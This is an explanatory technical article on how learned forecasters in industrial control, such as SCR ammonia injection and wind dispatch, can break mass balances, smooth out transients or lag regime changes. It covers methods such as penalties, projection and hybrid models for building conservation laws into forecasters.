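# Physical-consistency failures of learned forecasters in industrial control: broken balances, smoothed transients and late response to regime changes

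## How plants use learned forecasters

A learned forecaster is a model fitted to past plant data that predicts future values of one or more plant variables, such as the nitrogen oxides leaving a power station, the carbon monoxide in a cement kiln or the output of a wind turbine. Most industrial controllers work without a forecast. They compare an instrument reading with a target and adjust a valve. Plants use forecasters when the reading comes too late to act on, as in ammonia injection for nitrogen-oxide control, or when someone has to commit equipment hours before anyone knows how much the system will need, as in power dispatch with wind.

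### Ammonia injection as a control loop

Burning coal, oil or gas produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to acid rain and smog. In selective catalytic reduction (SCR), the plant injects ammonia into the flue gas ahead of a catalyst, where the ammonia and NOx react to form nitrogen and water vapour. Sorrels, Randall and colleagues (2019) count more than 1,000 SCR systems in the United States in *Selective Catalytic Reduction*, a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's manual on pollution-control costs. The chemistry determines the ammonia dose quite closely. Nitric oxide makes up 90 to 95 per cent of the NOx in flue gas, and removing one molecule of it takes one molecule of ammonia. Plants typically inject about 1.05 moles of ammonia for each mole of NOx they remove.

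Too little ammonia lets NOx escape up the stack, while too much causes ammonia slip, in which some of the ammonia leaves the unit unreacted. Slip wastes reagent, and the ammonia combines with sulphur trioxide in the gas to form salts that foul the catalyst and downstream equipment. Operating permits typically cap slip at 2 to 10 parts per million.

The conventional way to set the dose is feedback. An analyser measures NOx at the outlet, a controller subtracts the setpoint (the target value) from the reading, and the difference, the error $e$, drives the ammonia valve. The usual controller is of the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) type, whose output is

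$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The proportional term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the integral term to accumulated error, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), PID controllers run most loops in the chemical industry, largely because most processes stay near a steady state, where a linear approximation of the plant is good enough. They do worse on strongly nonlinear processes with no steady state in the range of interest.

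An SCR unit behind a boiler that follows the grid's demand is hard to control with PID. Gas analysers draw samples through a long pipe, so their readings reach the controller about a minute late. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2020) report in *Dynamic inferential NOx emission prediction model with delay estimation* that every 50 minutes the analyser spends about five minutes blowing its sampling line clean, while the controller works from a frozen value. The gas also takes time to pass through the unit, and that time varies with the flow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *DSPR*, a paper on a forecasting network of that name, put this delay at 45 to 185 seconds for one industrial unit. The grid's automatic commands also keep changing the boiler's load, which changes the coal feed, the air supply and the NOx.

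Feedforward, a partial remedy that engineers used long before machine learning, acts on a measured or forecast disturbance before its effect appears at the output. In SCR, the controller calculates the ammonia demand from the NOx entering the unit and injects that amount at once, and feedback from the outlet corrects the remainder. Power Magazine's *Tuning Ammonia Flow to Optimize SCR Performance* describes such a loop, with no learned model, at the Deerhaven plant in Florida. It held outlet NOx within 2 per cent of setpoint from 40 to 100 per cent load, compared with swings of 5 to 6 per cent under the older scheme. A fair test of a learned forecaster would compare it with a loop like this one rather than a badly tuned PID controller.

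Feedforward control also has a weakness, because the inlet NOx reading comes from an analyser as slow as the one at the outlet. The boiler's instruments for air flow, load and oxygen register a change sooner, so a model that predicts inlet NOx from them can help the controller adjust the ammonia valve earlier.

### Power dispatch with wind

Grids store little electricity relative to what they deliver, so supply must match demand from second to second. If it does not, the grid's frequency drifts from its nominal 50 or 60 hertz, and if it drifts too far, protective equipment starts to disconnect generators and customers. Dispatchers decide which generators run and at what output. Large thermal units can take hours to start and can change their output only at a limited rate, so dispatchers have to commit them in advance, based on forecasts of demand and wind.

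Reserves cover the error in those forecasts. Suppose that demand for the next hour is 1,000 megawatts and the wind forecast is 300. The dispatcher schedules 700 megawatts from other plants and keeps another 60 in reserve that can respond within minutes. If the wind delivers 250 megawatts, the reserve makes up the missing 50. If the wind delivers 200, the reserve falls 40 megawatts short, and the dispatcher must quickly import power or cut customers off. Reserve costs money even when it isn't used, because a plant held below full output has unsold capacity. Dispatchers therefore size the reserve to the forecast errors they expect. A ramp, which is a large change in power output within a short time, is the event most likely to exceed it.

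Operational wind forecasts for the hours and days ahead rely on weather models. The wind test in Zhang and Wang instead predicts a single turbine's output two to eight hours ahead from that turbine's recent readings, without a weather forecast. Its results are more relevant to how learned models treat fluctuating power data than to the forecasts a dispatcher with a weather service would see.

### How a forecaster learns

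Learned forecasters predict NOx directly from a plant's operating records instead of from the physics of combustion. *Prediction of NOx Emissions in Thermal Power Plants* gives the usual reason, which is that the process inside a large boiler is too complicated for an accurate physical model, while modern control systems record large amounts of operating data.

At time $t$, the model takes the last $L$ readings of a set of plant variables and predicts the next $H$ values of one target variable. $L$ is the history window and $H$ is the horizon. The SCR data in Zhang and Wang consist of nine variables, including inlet NOx, ammonia flow and gas temperature, recorded every ten seconds for 30 days. The target is outlet NOx. In one of their tests, the history window and the horizon are both 24 readings, or four minutes. Slower plants need longer history windows. *Machine Learning Prediction of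 NOx Emissions from Sewage Sludge Incineration* uses up to 30 minutes of history to capture the delays of an incinerator.

Training consists of sliding this window along the records and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\hat{y}_{t+h}-y_{t+h}\right)^2,$$

averaged again over all the windows. Here $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $y$ the value that the plant later recorded. Developers then test the model on later data that played no part in training. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all futures that could follow a given history.

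The formula gives an error of five units the same weight whether or not the predicted value is physically possible, and whether the error occurs during steady operation or in the minute when emissions cross the legal limit.

Two ideas from process engineering describe what the formula leaves out. One is the mass balance, the rule that what enters a unit plus what is made in it equals what leaves, what is consumed and what accumulates. Suppose 100 moles of NOx enter an SCR unit while the plant injects 60 moles of ammonia. Each molecule of ammonia can remove about one molecule of NOx, so about 40 moles of NOx should remain at the outlet. A forecast of 20 moles cannot be right unless the catalyst is also releasing ammonia it stored earlier, which the accumulation term accounts for.

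An operating regime is a range of conditions within which a plant behaves in roughly one way. Sorrels and colleagues give the example of a coal-fired boiler whose flue gas reaches the SCR unit at about 370°C at full load and 300°C at half load. At the lower temperature the reaction slows, and if the gas becomes too cool for the catalyst, more ammonia slips through unreacted. The same ammonia dose then produces a different outlet reading, and a forecaster trained mostly on full-load data has little basis for predicting that reading.

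### Advice, feedforward and model predictive control

The harm that a bad forecast can do depends on what the plant connects it to.

In the mildest arrangement, the forecast appears on a screen and an operator or dispatcher decides whether to act on it. A wrong forecast does damage only if that person believes it, and they can check it against other instruments. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with partners from six other countries, advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. It also warns that operators who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed and can lose the skill of running the equipment without it. Human review therefore becomes a weaker safeguard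 the longer operators work with a reliable forecaster.

When the forecast serves as a feedforward signal, the controller moves the valve without human review. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction and Control of the Nitrogen Oxides Emission for Environmental Protection Goal*, designed such a system for a large coal-fired unit. Their model predicts inlet NOx 60 seconds ahead, and the controller converts the predicted change into an ammonia dose by multiplying it by the gas flow, the removal efficiency and the ratio of the molar masses. Any error in the forecast causes a proportional error in the dose.

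Near a steady 800 megawatts, Liu and colleagues' basic model had a root-mean-square error of 6.9 mg/m³. When the load rose to 900 megawatts, the error was 26.8 mg/m³ and the forecast was too high, which would have led to too much ammonia. Average outlet NOx of about 37 mg/m³ after 80 per cent removal implies an inlet concentration near 185 mg/m³, so the larger error corresponds to roughly a seventh of the ammonia dose. Liu and colleagues added a second learned model to correct the first, and they note that plants usually limit the speed and size of feedforward moves. The PID controller also stays in place and corrects forecast errors, but only after the delayed outlet reading arrives.

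The reported benefits of forecast-driven feedforward are modest and come from simulation. Liu and colleagues report a 20 per cent fall in the standard deviation of outlet NOx. Their results table lists the opposite, 5.8 mg/m³ with the forecast and 4.7 without, but the column headings are probably swapped, since 4.7 is about 20 per cent below 5.8. Li, Zhuo and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable prediction model for NOx mass concentration at SCR reactor inlet*, trained a neural network on data from a 330-megawatt plant and obtained 25 seconds of warning. In their simulation, the deviation of outlet NOx from its setpoint fell by 28 per cent and the peak ammonia slip by 22 per cent.

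Model predictive control (MPC) gives the forecaster the most influence. At each step, the controller uses an internal model to predict the results of many possible sequences of future actions. It chooses the sequence with the best predicted outcome, applies only the first action, and repeats the process with new measurements. For an SCR unit, the best sequence might be the one that keeps outlet NOx closest to setpoint with the least valve movement, subject to a limit on slip. Conventional MPC assumes the internal model is known, as *Data-driven Model Predictive Control using MATLAB* (2025) explains, while data-driven MPC identifies it from plant records. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in the sciences, cites work in which recurrent neural networks used as the internal model outperformed linear models fitted to data. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025),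 a review, identifies the main weakness as inaccurate predictions in conditions absent from the training data, which degrade control.

MPC also requires a model that can predict what NOx would be under each ammonia dose the controller might choose, whereas ordinary forecasting only predicts what NOx will be. Plant records can be misleading about the effect of the dose. Ammonia destroys NOx, but in the data behind *Machine Learning Prediction of NOx Emissions from Sewage Sludge Incineration*, ammonia flow and NOx have a weak positive correlation of about 0.15 because operators inject more ammonia when NOx rises. A model that had only learned this correlation could still forecast NOx well enough for a display, but in an MPC controller it would recommend cutting ammonia to lower NOx.

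Dispatch software that recalculates the generating schedule every few minutes works on a similar principle to MPC, but has the advantage that its decisions don't change the wind.

Developers' labels are a poor guide to how a plant uses a forecaster. Zhang and Wang describe theirs as decision support, but for judging risk it is automatic control. They report that since October 2025 it has run in closed loop on a cement line producing 5,000 tonnes a day, where it directs ammonia injection in place of the earlier PID strategy. They say it does not replace the safety instrumented system, the separate protective system that brings a plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit.

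### Three faults that an average can hide

Zhang and Wang list three ways a learned forecaster can fail even when its average error is low. It can break a mass balance, predicting values that imply material has appeared from nowhere or vanished. It can over-smooth, losing the real variable's peaks, steps and oscillations. It can also lag, showing a change, typically of operating regime, later than it happens.

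A short made-up series shows how the average hides such a failure. The values are outlet NOx in mg/m³, taken once a minute, at a plant with a limit of 50.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat forecast | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Early forecast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

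The flat forecast is wrong by 5 in nine of the ten minutes and by 45 in the other, which gives a mean squared error of 225. The early forecast is exactly right in eight minutes and wrong by 50 in two, which gives 500. The flat forecast also has the lower mean absolute error, at 9 compared with 10. But it never rises above 35, so an operator who relied on it would learn of the breach from the analyser, a minute after it happened.

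## What it means for a forecast to break a mass balance

A mass balance covers one substance in one part of the plant over one period. The balance residual is the amount by which a set of predicted or measured values fails to satisfy it:

$$r = \text{in} + \text{generated} - \text{out} - \text{consumed} - \text{accumulated}.$$

A residual of zero means that the values account for all the material. A positive residual means that some material is unaccounted for, and a negative one means that some material has no source.

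Take the ammonia in an SCR unit. Suppose a forecaster predicts that over the next minute 100 moles of NOx will enter and 20 will leave, while the plant injects 75 moles of ammonia and 2 slip through. No ammonia forms inside the unit. Removing 80 moles of NOx consumes about 80 moles of ammonia, so if the amount stored on the catalyst stays the same,

$$r = 75 + 0 - 2 - 80 - 0 = -7 \text{ moles}.$$

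The predicted reaction uses 7 more moles of ammonia per minute than were injected. Ammonia stored on the catalyst could supply the difference for a minute or two, making the accumulation term −7 and the residual zero. It could not do so for an hour of similar forecasts, because the catalyst would have to release 420 moles without being replenished.

### Broken balances, bias and impossible values

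A forecast can be badly wrong and still balance. The table compares four made-up forecasts of the same minute, in moles, again assuming that the catalyst's store does not change. The last column gives the sum of the squared errors of the four predicted values.

| | NOx in | NOx out | Ammonia injected | Ammonia slip | Residual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 100 | 27 | 75 | 2 | 0 | |
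| Broken balance | 100 | 20 | 75 | 2 | −7 | 49 |
| Everything 10 per cent high | 110 | 29.7 | 82.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 164 |
| Negative slip | 100 | 22 | 75 | −3 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong ammonia dose | 100 | 42 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 450 |

A forecaster that always runs 10 per cent high is biased, but its forecasts still balance because the error scales every term equally. A slip of −3 moles is physically impossible, but the terms still add up. The forecast with the wrong dose is inaccurate, but it balances too. The only forecast that breaks the balance has the smallest squared error of the four, so checking the residual and checking accuracy can't replace each other.

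In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a larger example, a vinyl acetate plant, and trained two kinds of model on its data. One had the mass balances built in, and the other was a pure neural network that preserved no balance. Both fitted the measurements closely. When the models were used to find the most profitable operating point, the worst pure network's result lost more than half the possible profit, and that of the worst model with balances still lost nearly 30 per cent. Building in the balances helped, but it didn't correct the reaction rates, which those models had to learn from data.

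Many plant forecasters predict only one variable, which can violate a mass balance only if the model's inputs supply the other terms. Zhang and Wang's SCR forecaster, for example, predicts only outlet NOx. Gas takes 45 to 185 seconds to cross that unit, so the gas that will leave in the next 45 seconds has already passed the inlet, and the plant's records contain its NOx and ammonia values, except any the analyser has yet to report. An engineer can check the start of the forecast against those values. The gas that will leave at the end of the four-minute horizon has not yet entered the unit when the forecast is made, so the engineer has to assume an inlet concentration and an ammonia flow to check that part of the forecast.

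### Why squared error leaves linear balances intact

An ideal model trained just to reduce squared error never breaks a balance that involves only addition and subtraction, even with no chemistry built into it.

A linear balance has the form $a_1y_1 + \dots + a_ny_n = b$, where the $y_i$ are the predicted quantities, the $a_i$ are fixed coefficients and $b$ is known when the forecast is made. For the SCR unit above, it is

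$$\text{ammonia injected} - \text{slip} - \text{NOx in} + \text{NOx out} = 0.$$

Suppose that every future that could follow the history $h$ satisfies the balance. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}[y_i \mid h] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i a_i y_i \,\Big|\, h\Big] = b.$$

The left-hand side is the balance applied to the conditional means, so the ideal squared-error forecasts satisfy it too.

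Suppose the outcome in the table is one of two equally likely futures, and the other is a minute at higher load with 140 moles of NOx in, 40 out, 104 moles of ammonia injected and 4 slipping through. Both balance. The averages are 120, 33.5, 89.5 and 3, and they balance as well, since 120 − 33.5 and 89.5 − 3 are both 86.5, even though the plant will never run a minute with those values. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, prove that this result depends on both the forecast being a mean and the constraint being linear. A mean forecast can break a curved constraint, and other summaries of the possible futures can break even a linear one.

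Climate modellers have used the same arithmetic. In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest, which is an average of many decision trees, to reproduce the heating and drying that convection causes in a climate model. Each tree's prediction is the mean of a group of training samples. Every sample conserved energy, and energy in their model is a linear function of temperature and humidity, so the forest conserved energy exactly. It also never predicted negative rainfall, because an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative. The small neural networks they tried first needed a correction afterwards to conserve energy. For a later forest, *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling* (2020) reports a typical residual of 0.35 watts per square metre, against predicted energy changes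 of about 65. It attributes at least part of the residual to approximations in calculating it.

### How linear balances break in practice

The proof assumes that the forecasts are conditional means, that they are all conditioned on the same history, and that every possible future satisfies the mass balance. Real forecasters can violate any of these assumptions.

No fitted model reaches the conditional mean exactly, and a model trained on little data can be far from it. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling*, measured the effect on two simulated batch reactors, with 5 per cent noise added to the data. For the first reactor, an ordinary network's mean balance violation, in scaled units, fell from 0.121 with one training run to 0.030 with six and 0.014 with thirty. For the second, it fell from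 0.127 to 0.017 over the same range. Sixty runs brought no further improvement. By then a network with the balances built in did no better (0.015 and 0.020), so poor fitting probably doesn't explain the remaining violation.

Training a separate model for each output makes the problem worse, because nothing makes the errors of one model cancel those of another. In *A nudge to the truth*, Sturm and Silva (2024) measured how many atoms separate models create or destroy when predicting atmospheric chemistry. They simulated a million one-hour runs of the reactions that form ozone and trained one boosted-tree model per chemical species to predict how much that species would change over five minutes. The check is to count atoms. For example, if the models predict that nitric oxide rises by 3 parts per billion while nitrogen dioxide falls by only 2, and no other nitrogen compound changes, they have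 created one part per billion of nitrogen atoms.

On the 100,000 runs that Sturm and Silva held back for testing, the largest imbalance was 4.92 parts per billion in five minutes. Most were a few tenths of a part per billion, or roughly a tenth of the five-minute change in many of the species. The imbalances centred on zero, so the models did not add or remove atoms on average. The predictions also explained at least 97 per cent of the variance for every species, so a developer who checked only average error and bias would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Both these models and O'Gorman and Dwyer's are built from trees, but O'Gorman and Dwyer's single forest averages the same samples for all its outputs, while Sturm and Silva's separate models combine the data differently for each output.

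Separate models that use different inputs can break the balance even when each gives the best possible forecast from its own inputs. In the example above of two equally likely minutes, suppose that only the model for inlet NOx receives the grid's load command. When the command is for high load, that model correctly predicts 140 moles. The others, without the command, predict their averages of 33.5, 89.5 and 3, and the residual is −20 moles. Business forecasters have the same problem with sales by shop and region, and *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) notes that independently produced forecasts of related series will not add up to their totals.

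The choice of training loss can also cause a forecast to break a balance. Some developers minimise absolute error instead of squared error because it is less sensitive to outliers. The best forecast is then the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and the medians of several quantities generally do not add up to the median of their total. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) gives an example with two independent quantities, each with a mean of 2 and a long upper tail. Each has a median of 1.678, so the medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672. The means sum to 4, which is also the mean of the total.

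Adding up high percentiles, which a dispatcher might use to size reserves, usually errs in the other direction, giving too high a total. The sum of each wind farm's 95th percentile shortfall tends to exceed the 95th percentile of the total shortfall, because separate farms seldom all have their worst hour at once. In Australian tourism data covering 76 regions, Hu and Kang found that two reasonable ways of calculating a national 95th percentile typically differed by 1.6 times the width of the forecast's own 90 per cent interval. The sum can also be too low. Suppose two generators each have an independent 4 per cent chance of failing in the next hour. The 95th percentile of failures is zero for each generator but one for the pair, because the chance of at least one failure is nearly 8 per cent.

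Finally, the measurements a forecaster learns to predict may not balance. If the ammonia meter reads 4 per cent high, the records will show 78 moles where the plant injected 75, and a well-trained forecaster will reproduce the 3 surplus moles. *Development of Mass and Energy Constrained Neural Networks* (2022) addresses this problem with networks whose outputs balance even when the training measurements do not. If the meter's error is constant, though, forcing the outputs to balance may shift part of that error onto variables that were right.

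Unmeasured streams have much the same effect as a faulty meter. If air leaks into a duct, the measured outflow exceeds the measured inflow, and the forecast outflow will exceed the forecast inflow too. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Advancing multi-site emission control*) model 13 waste incinerators and estimate the pollutant load entering with the waste as the steam flow times a learned constant. When one side of a balance is estimated this way, a large residual may mean only that the waste had changed.

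### Balances that multiply variables

Ying and colleagues' balance has another complication, which better metering would not remove. They calculate the pollutant load leaving the stack by multiplying the flow of flue gas by the concentration of pollutants in it, and the linear result does not cover products of variables.

Suppose the next hour has two equally likely outcomes. At low load, the flow is 100,000 m³/h and the concentration is 200 mg/m³, which gives 20 kg of pollutant an hour. At high load, the flow is 200,000 m³/h and the concentration is 400 mg/m³, which gives 80 kg/h. A forecaster that minimises squared error will predict the mean flow, 150,000 m³/h, and the mean concentration, 300 mg/m³. The product of these two predictions is 45 kg/h, but the mean pollutant mass flow is 50 kg/h.

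The missing 5 kg/h is the covariance, the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. With flow $F$ and concentration $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}[FC] = \mathbb{E}[F]\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \operatorname{cov}(F, C).$$

In both outcomes, flow and concentration differ from their means in the same direction, flow by 50,000 m³/h and concentration by 100 mg/m³. The product of these deviations is 5 million mg/h, or 5 kg/h. If extra air diluted the gas, so that concentration fell as flow rose, the covariance would be negative and the product of the forecasts would be too high.

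Adding a third output for the pollutant mass does not close the gap. The best forecasts would be 150,000 m³/h, 300 mg/m³ and 50 kg/h. Each is correct as a mean, but the first two multiply to 45 kg/h, so the three together break the balance. A non-zero residual in a balance of this kind may therefore reflect only uncertainty about the future, and does not show that the forecaster is faulty. Halving both deviations cuts the gap to a quarter, or 1.25 kg/h, and it disappears if either variable is known exactly.

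This matters for ammonia injection because the required dose depends on the mass of NOx, which is flow times concentration. Liu and colleagues' feedforward controller multiplies a forecast NOx change by the measured gas flow. That flow barely changes over the 60-second horizon, so the covariance is negligible. On a plant like the one in the example, a controller that forecast both variables further ahead would inject 10 per cent too little ammonia on average. It would also be badly wrong in every hour, because it would dose for 45 kg/h of NOx when the actual rate was either 20 or 80 kg/h.

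### Judging a residual against the instruments

A residual means little unless we know how well the plant's own measurements balance, and they seldom do. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) attributes this to random error in every instrument and occasional gross errors from bad calibration, broken meters and unsuspected leaks. Engineers deal with the random error by data reconciliation, which adjusts the readings as little as possible to make them balance. The method accounts for each meter's precision, so it changes readings from imprecise meters a lot and those from precise meters hardly at all.

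For a single linear balance whose meters have independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the adjusted reading is

$$\hat{y}_i = y_i - \frac{a_i\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2\sigma_j^2}\,r,$$

where $r$ is the residual of the raw readings. Tamhane and Mah give data for a unit with two inlets, two outlets and no reaction. The table shows them in pound-moles per hour, with the adjusted values that follow.

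| Stream | Reading | Standard deviation | Adjusted to balance total flow | Adjusted to balance each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet 1 | 185.8 | 17 | 186.7 | 167.6 |
| Inlet 2 | 4,793.5 | 50 | 4,801.0 | 4,859.4 |
| Outlet 1 | 1,229.5 | 24 | 1,227.8 | 1,173.0 |
| Outlet 2 | 3,880.0 | 200 | 3,759.9 | 3,854.0 |

The readings add up to 4,979.3 in and 5,109.5 out, a residual of −130.2. Combining the four meters' standard deviations gives a standard deviation of 208 for the residual, so this imbalance is well within their ordinary scatter. Reconciliation assigns 92 per cent of the correction to outlet 2, which has by far the least precise meter.

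The gas in this unit has three components, however, and each must balance separately. Tamhane and Mah treat the composition of every stream as known, which turns one balance into three. If the meter on outlet 2 were the only one at fault, the first component's imbalance would imply that it reads about 96 too high and the third component's would imply 285, so no single correction to that meter satisfies both. The standard test adds up the squared adjustments, each divided by its meter's variance. Here the sum is about 8.5, above the limit of 7.8 that random error alone would exceed one time in twenty. The adjustments to inlet 2 and outlet 1 are the suspicious ones, and one of those two meters probably has a gross error that the check on total flow did not detect.

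When a plant reconciles compositions as well as flows, its balances again contain products of two uncertain quantities, so the formula above no longer applies directly. In *Mass Balance Reconciliation for Bilinear Systems*, Fellaou and Bounahmidi (2016) reconciled both at a Moroccan cement works.

Reconciliation is still routine engineering, and in the energy industry it has its own German standard. Mazurié, Jardin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reconciliation for Industrial Experiments*, tested it at the French utility EDF on a water loop with deliberate defects, such as a rough weld or a step in the pipe's diameter. It detected the most pronounced defects. On a ventilation test rig, it identified two experiments that nobody had realized were invalid. Its main weakness is that it assumes sensors have no constant error. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation*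 (2024) warns that any such error carries over into the reconciled values unless engineers find and remove it first. Finding it requires redundant measurements, which many plants lack.

The same reasoning applies to a forecast. Suppose the standard deviations in the SCR example are 3 moles for inlet NOx, 1 for outlet NOx, 2 for injected ammonia and 0.5 for slip. Combined, they give the residual a standard deviation of 3.8 moles. Noise alone would then produce an imbalance of 7 moles or more in the raw readings about one minute in sixteen, so a single forecast with a residual of −7 is weak evidence of a fault. Any conservation score needs to allow for this noise, or it will penalise forecasters for errors in the plant's meters.

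If the noise is independent from minute to minute, it contributes only about 0.4 moles to an average over a hundred forecasts, so a residual that averages −7 moles must come from a faulty instrument, an unmeasured stream or the forecaster itself. The plant's readings for the same hundred minutes help to identify the cause. If the residual computed from those readings also averages about −7 moles, the forecaster has probably learned the imbalance from the data, and the engineer should check the meters first. If it averages close to zero, the forecaster is creating the imbalance.

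## Building balances into a forecaster

When a plant's readings balance but its forecasts do not, developers can build the balance equation into the forecaster. They can penalise imbalance during training, adjust each forecast until it balances, or have the model predict all but one of the quantities and calculate the last from the equation.

The simplest case is a splitter, a pipe that divides one stream into two. Suppose 100 tonnes an hour enter, a figure the controller already has, and a forecaster trained only on data predicts outflows of 62 and 45. These add up to 107, which is 7 tonnes an hour more than enters.

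### Penalising imbalance during training

A soft penalty is an extra term in the training loss that discourages violations of a law without excluding them. For a balance $Ay = b$, where $y$ holds the outputs, $A$ their coefficients and $b$ the known total, the loss for one training example is

$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert A\hat{y} - b \rVert^2.$$

A larger weight $\lambda$ reduces the imbalance but increases the prediction error on the training records. If fitting the splitter's records alone would give outputs of 62 and 45 tonnes, minimising the full loss leaves an imbalance of $7/(1+2\lambda)$ tonnes. This is 2.3 tonnes when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.33 tonnes when it is 10, and it stays above zero for any finite $\lambda$.

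The weight on a balance penalty can also be too large. In *Physics-Informed Learning of Aerosol Microphysics* (2022), a network with too heavy a mass penalty could end up predicting zero for everything, because its outputs were changes in mass and zero change conserves mass exactly.

A weight that works well for one plant is a poor guide to the next, partly because it depends on units. Developers usually rescale variables before training, but the balance holds in physical units, and writing it in kilograms instead of tonnes makes a squared penalty a million times larger. In practice, they train the model with different weights and compare the results. *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry* (2026) tried five weights and kept the only one that improved all four of its diagnostics. Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, compared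 30 candidates for a simulated reactor.

Networks trained this way are usually called physics-informed neural networks, and Zhang and Wang's benchmark includes one as a baseline. The penalty acts only during training, so the model can still produce a forecast that doesn't balance once it is running.

### Projecting the forecast onto the balance

A hard constraint makes every output satisfy the law. The commonest kind, projection, replaces the raw forecast $\hat{y}$ with the closest set of values $\tilde{y}$ that balances, where "closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. At that point the correction is perpendicular to the set of balanced values, so $\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - A^{\mathsf T}\mu$ for some vector $\mu$. Substituting this into $A\tilde{y} = b$ gives $\mu$, and the result is

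$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - A^{\mathsf T}(AA^{\mathsf T})^{-1}(A\hat{y} - b).$$

For the splitter, $A = (1\;\;1)$, so $A\hat{y} - b = 107 - 100 = 7$ and $AA^{\mathsf T} = 2$. The correction lowers each outlet's forecast by 3.5 tonnes, to 58.5 and 41.5. The soft penalty approaches the same answer as its weight grows.

If the true values balance, projection never increases the total squared error. By Pythagoras' theorem, this total falls by the squared length of the correction, which here is $3.5^2 + 3.5^2 = 24.5$. If the outlets actually carry 60 and 40 tonnes, the total squared error falls from 29 to 4.5.

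The adjustment can still make an individual output less accurate. If the outlets actually carry 62 and 38 tonnes, the total squared error falls from 49 to 24.5, but the forecast for the first outlet, which was exactly right, becomes 3.5 tonnes too low.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the equations that define a constrained minimum of this kind, and a family of networks is named after them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) introduced the first, KKT-hPINN, which adds the projection to an ordinary network as a fixed final layer. In a model of a chemical plant that processes methanol and ethanol, the mass imbalance stayed around $10^{-7}$, close to the computer's rounding error.

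Developers can also train an ordinary network and project its forecasts afterwards, but the KKT-hPINN paper reports that the two procedures give sharply different results. When the projection layer is in place during training, the loss measures the error of the corrected forecast, so the network learns to reduce that error.

Projection onto a balance can still produce impossible values. The SCR forecast in the previous section had 100 moles of NOx in, 20 out, 75 moles of ammonia injected and 2 slipping through, which left a residual of −7. Projection changes each value by 1.75 moles, giving 98.25, 21.75, 76.75 and 0.25. With the same slip and a residual of −9, the corrected slip would have been −0.25. Preventing negative values requires an inequality constraint as well as the balance.

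### Computing one output from the others

In a hybrid model, a network predicts some quantities and a balance equation is used to calculate the rest. For the splitter, the network might predict 62 for the first outlet, and the equation would give 100 − 62 = 38 for the second. If the network predicted 45 for the second outlet instead, the equation would give 55 for the first. Both forecasts balance, but the error in the calculated outlet is as large as the error in the predicted one.

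Which output is computed from the balance therefore matters, especially when one quantity is a small difference between large ones. In the SCR unit, slip equals the ammonia injected minus the NOx removed. With the actual values from the earlier example, that is 75 − (100 − 27) = 2 moles. A forecast of inlet NOx that is 1 per cent too high halves the computed slip to 1 mole, and one that is 3 per cent too high makes it negative. Computing outlet NOx from the other three quantities is safer, because an error of 1 mole is only about 4 per cent of its true value.

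Material that accumulates inside a unit needs a different design because often no instrument measures it. *MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced a mass-conserving version of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of memory cells from one time step to the next. Each cell in this version holds an amount of material. The network divides incoming material among the cells in fractions that add up to one, redistributes material between cells without changing the total, and subtracts whatever leaves. When the developers let individual steps create or lose mass, accuracy fell, most of all for the redistribution step. In an SCR forecaster, the cells could represent ammonia stored on the catalyst.

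None of these methods can impose a balance on a model that lacks the necessary terms. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran 37 conservation tests on a published flood-forecasting LSTM that outputs only runoff and river discharge. It could not score the model on 26 of the tests, 24 of which required evaporation, storage or heat flows. A forecaster that predicts only outlet NOx has the same limitation.

### Enthalpy balances and other nonlinear laws

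An enthalpy balance accounts for heat the way a mass balance accounts for material. The heat a stream carries is its flow times its enthalpy per mole, which depends on temperature. If the network predicts both flow and temperature, the balance multiplies one output by a function of another, so the projection formula no longer applies.

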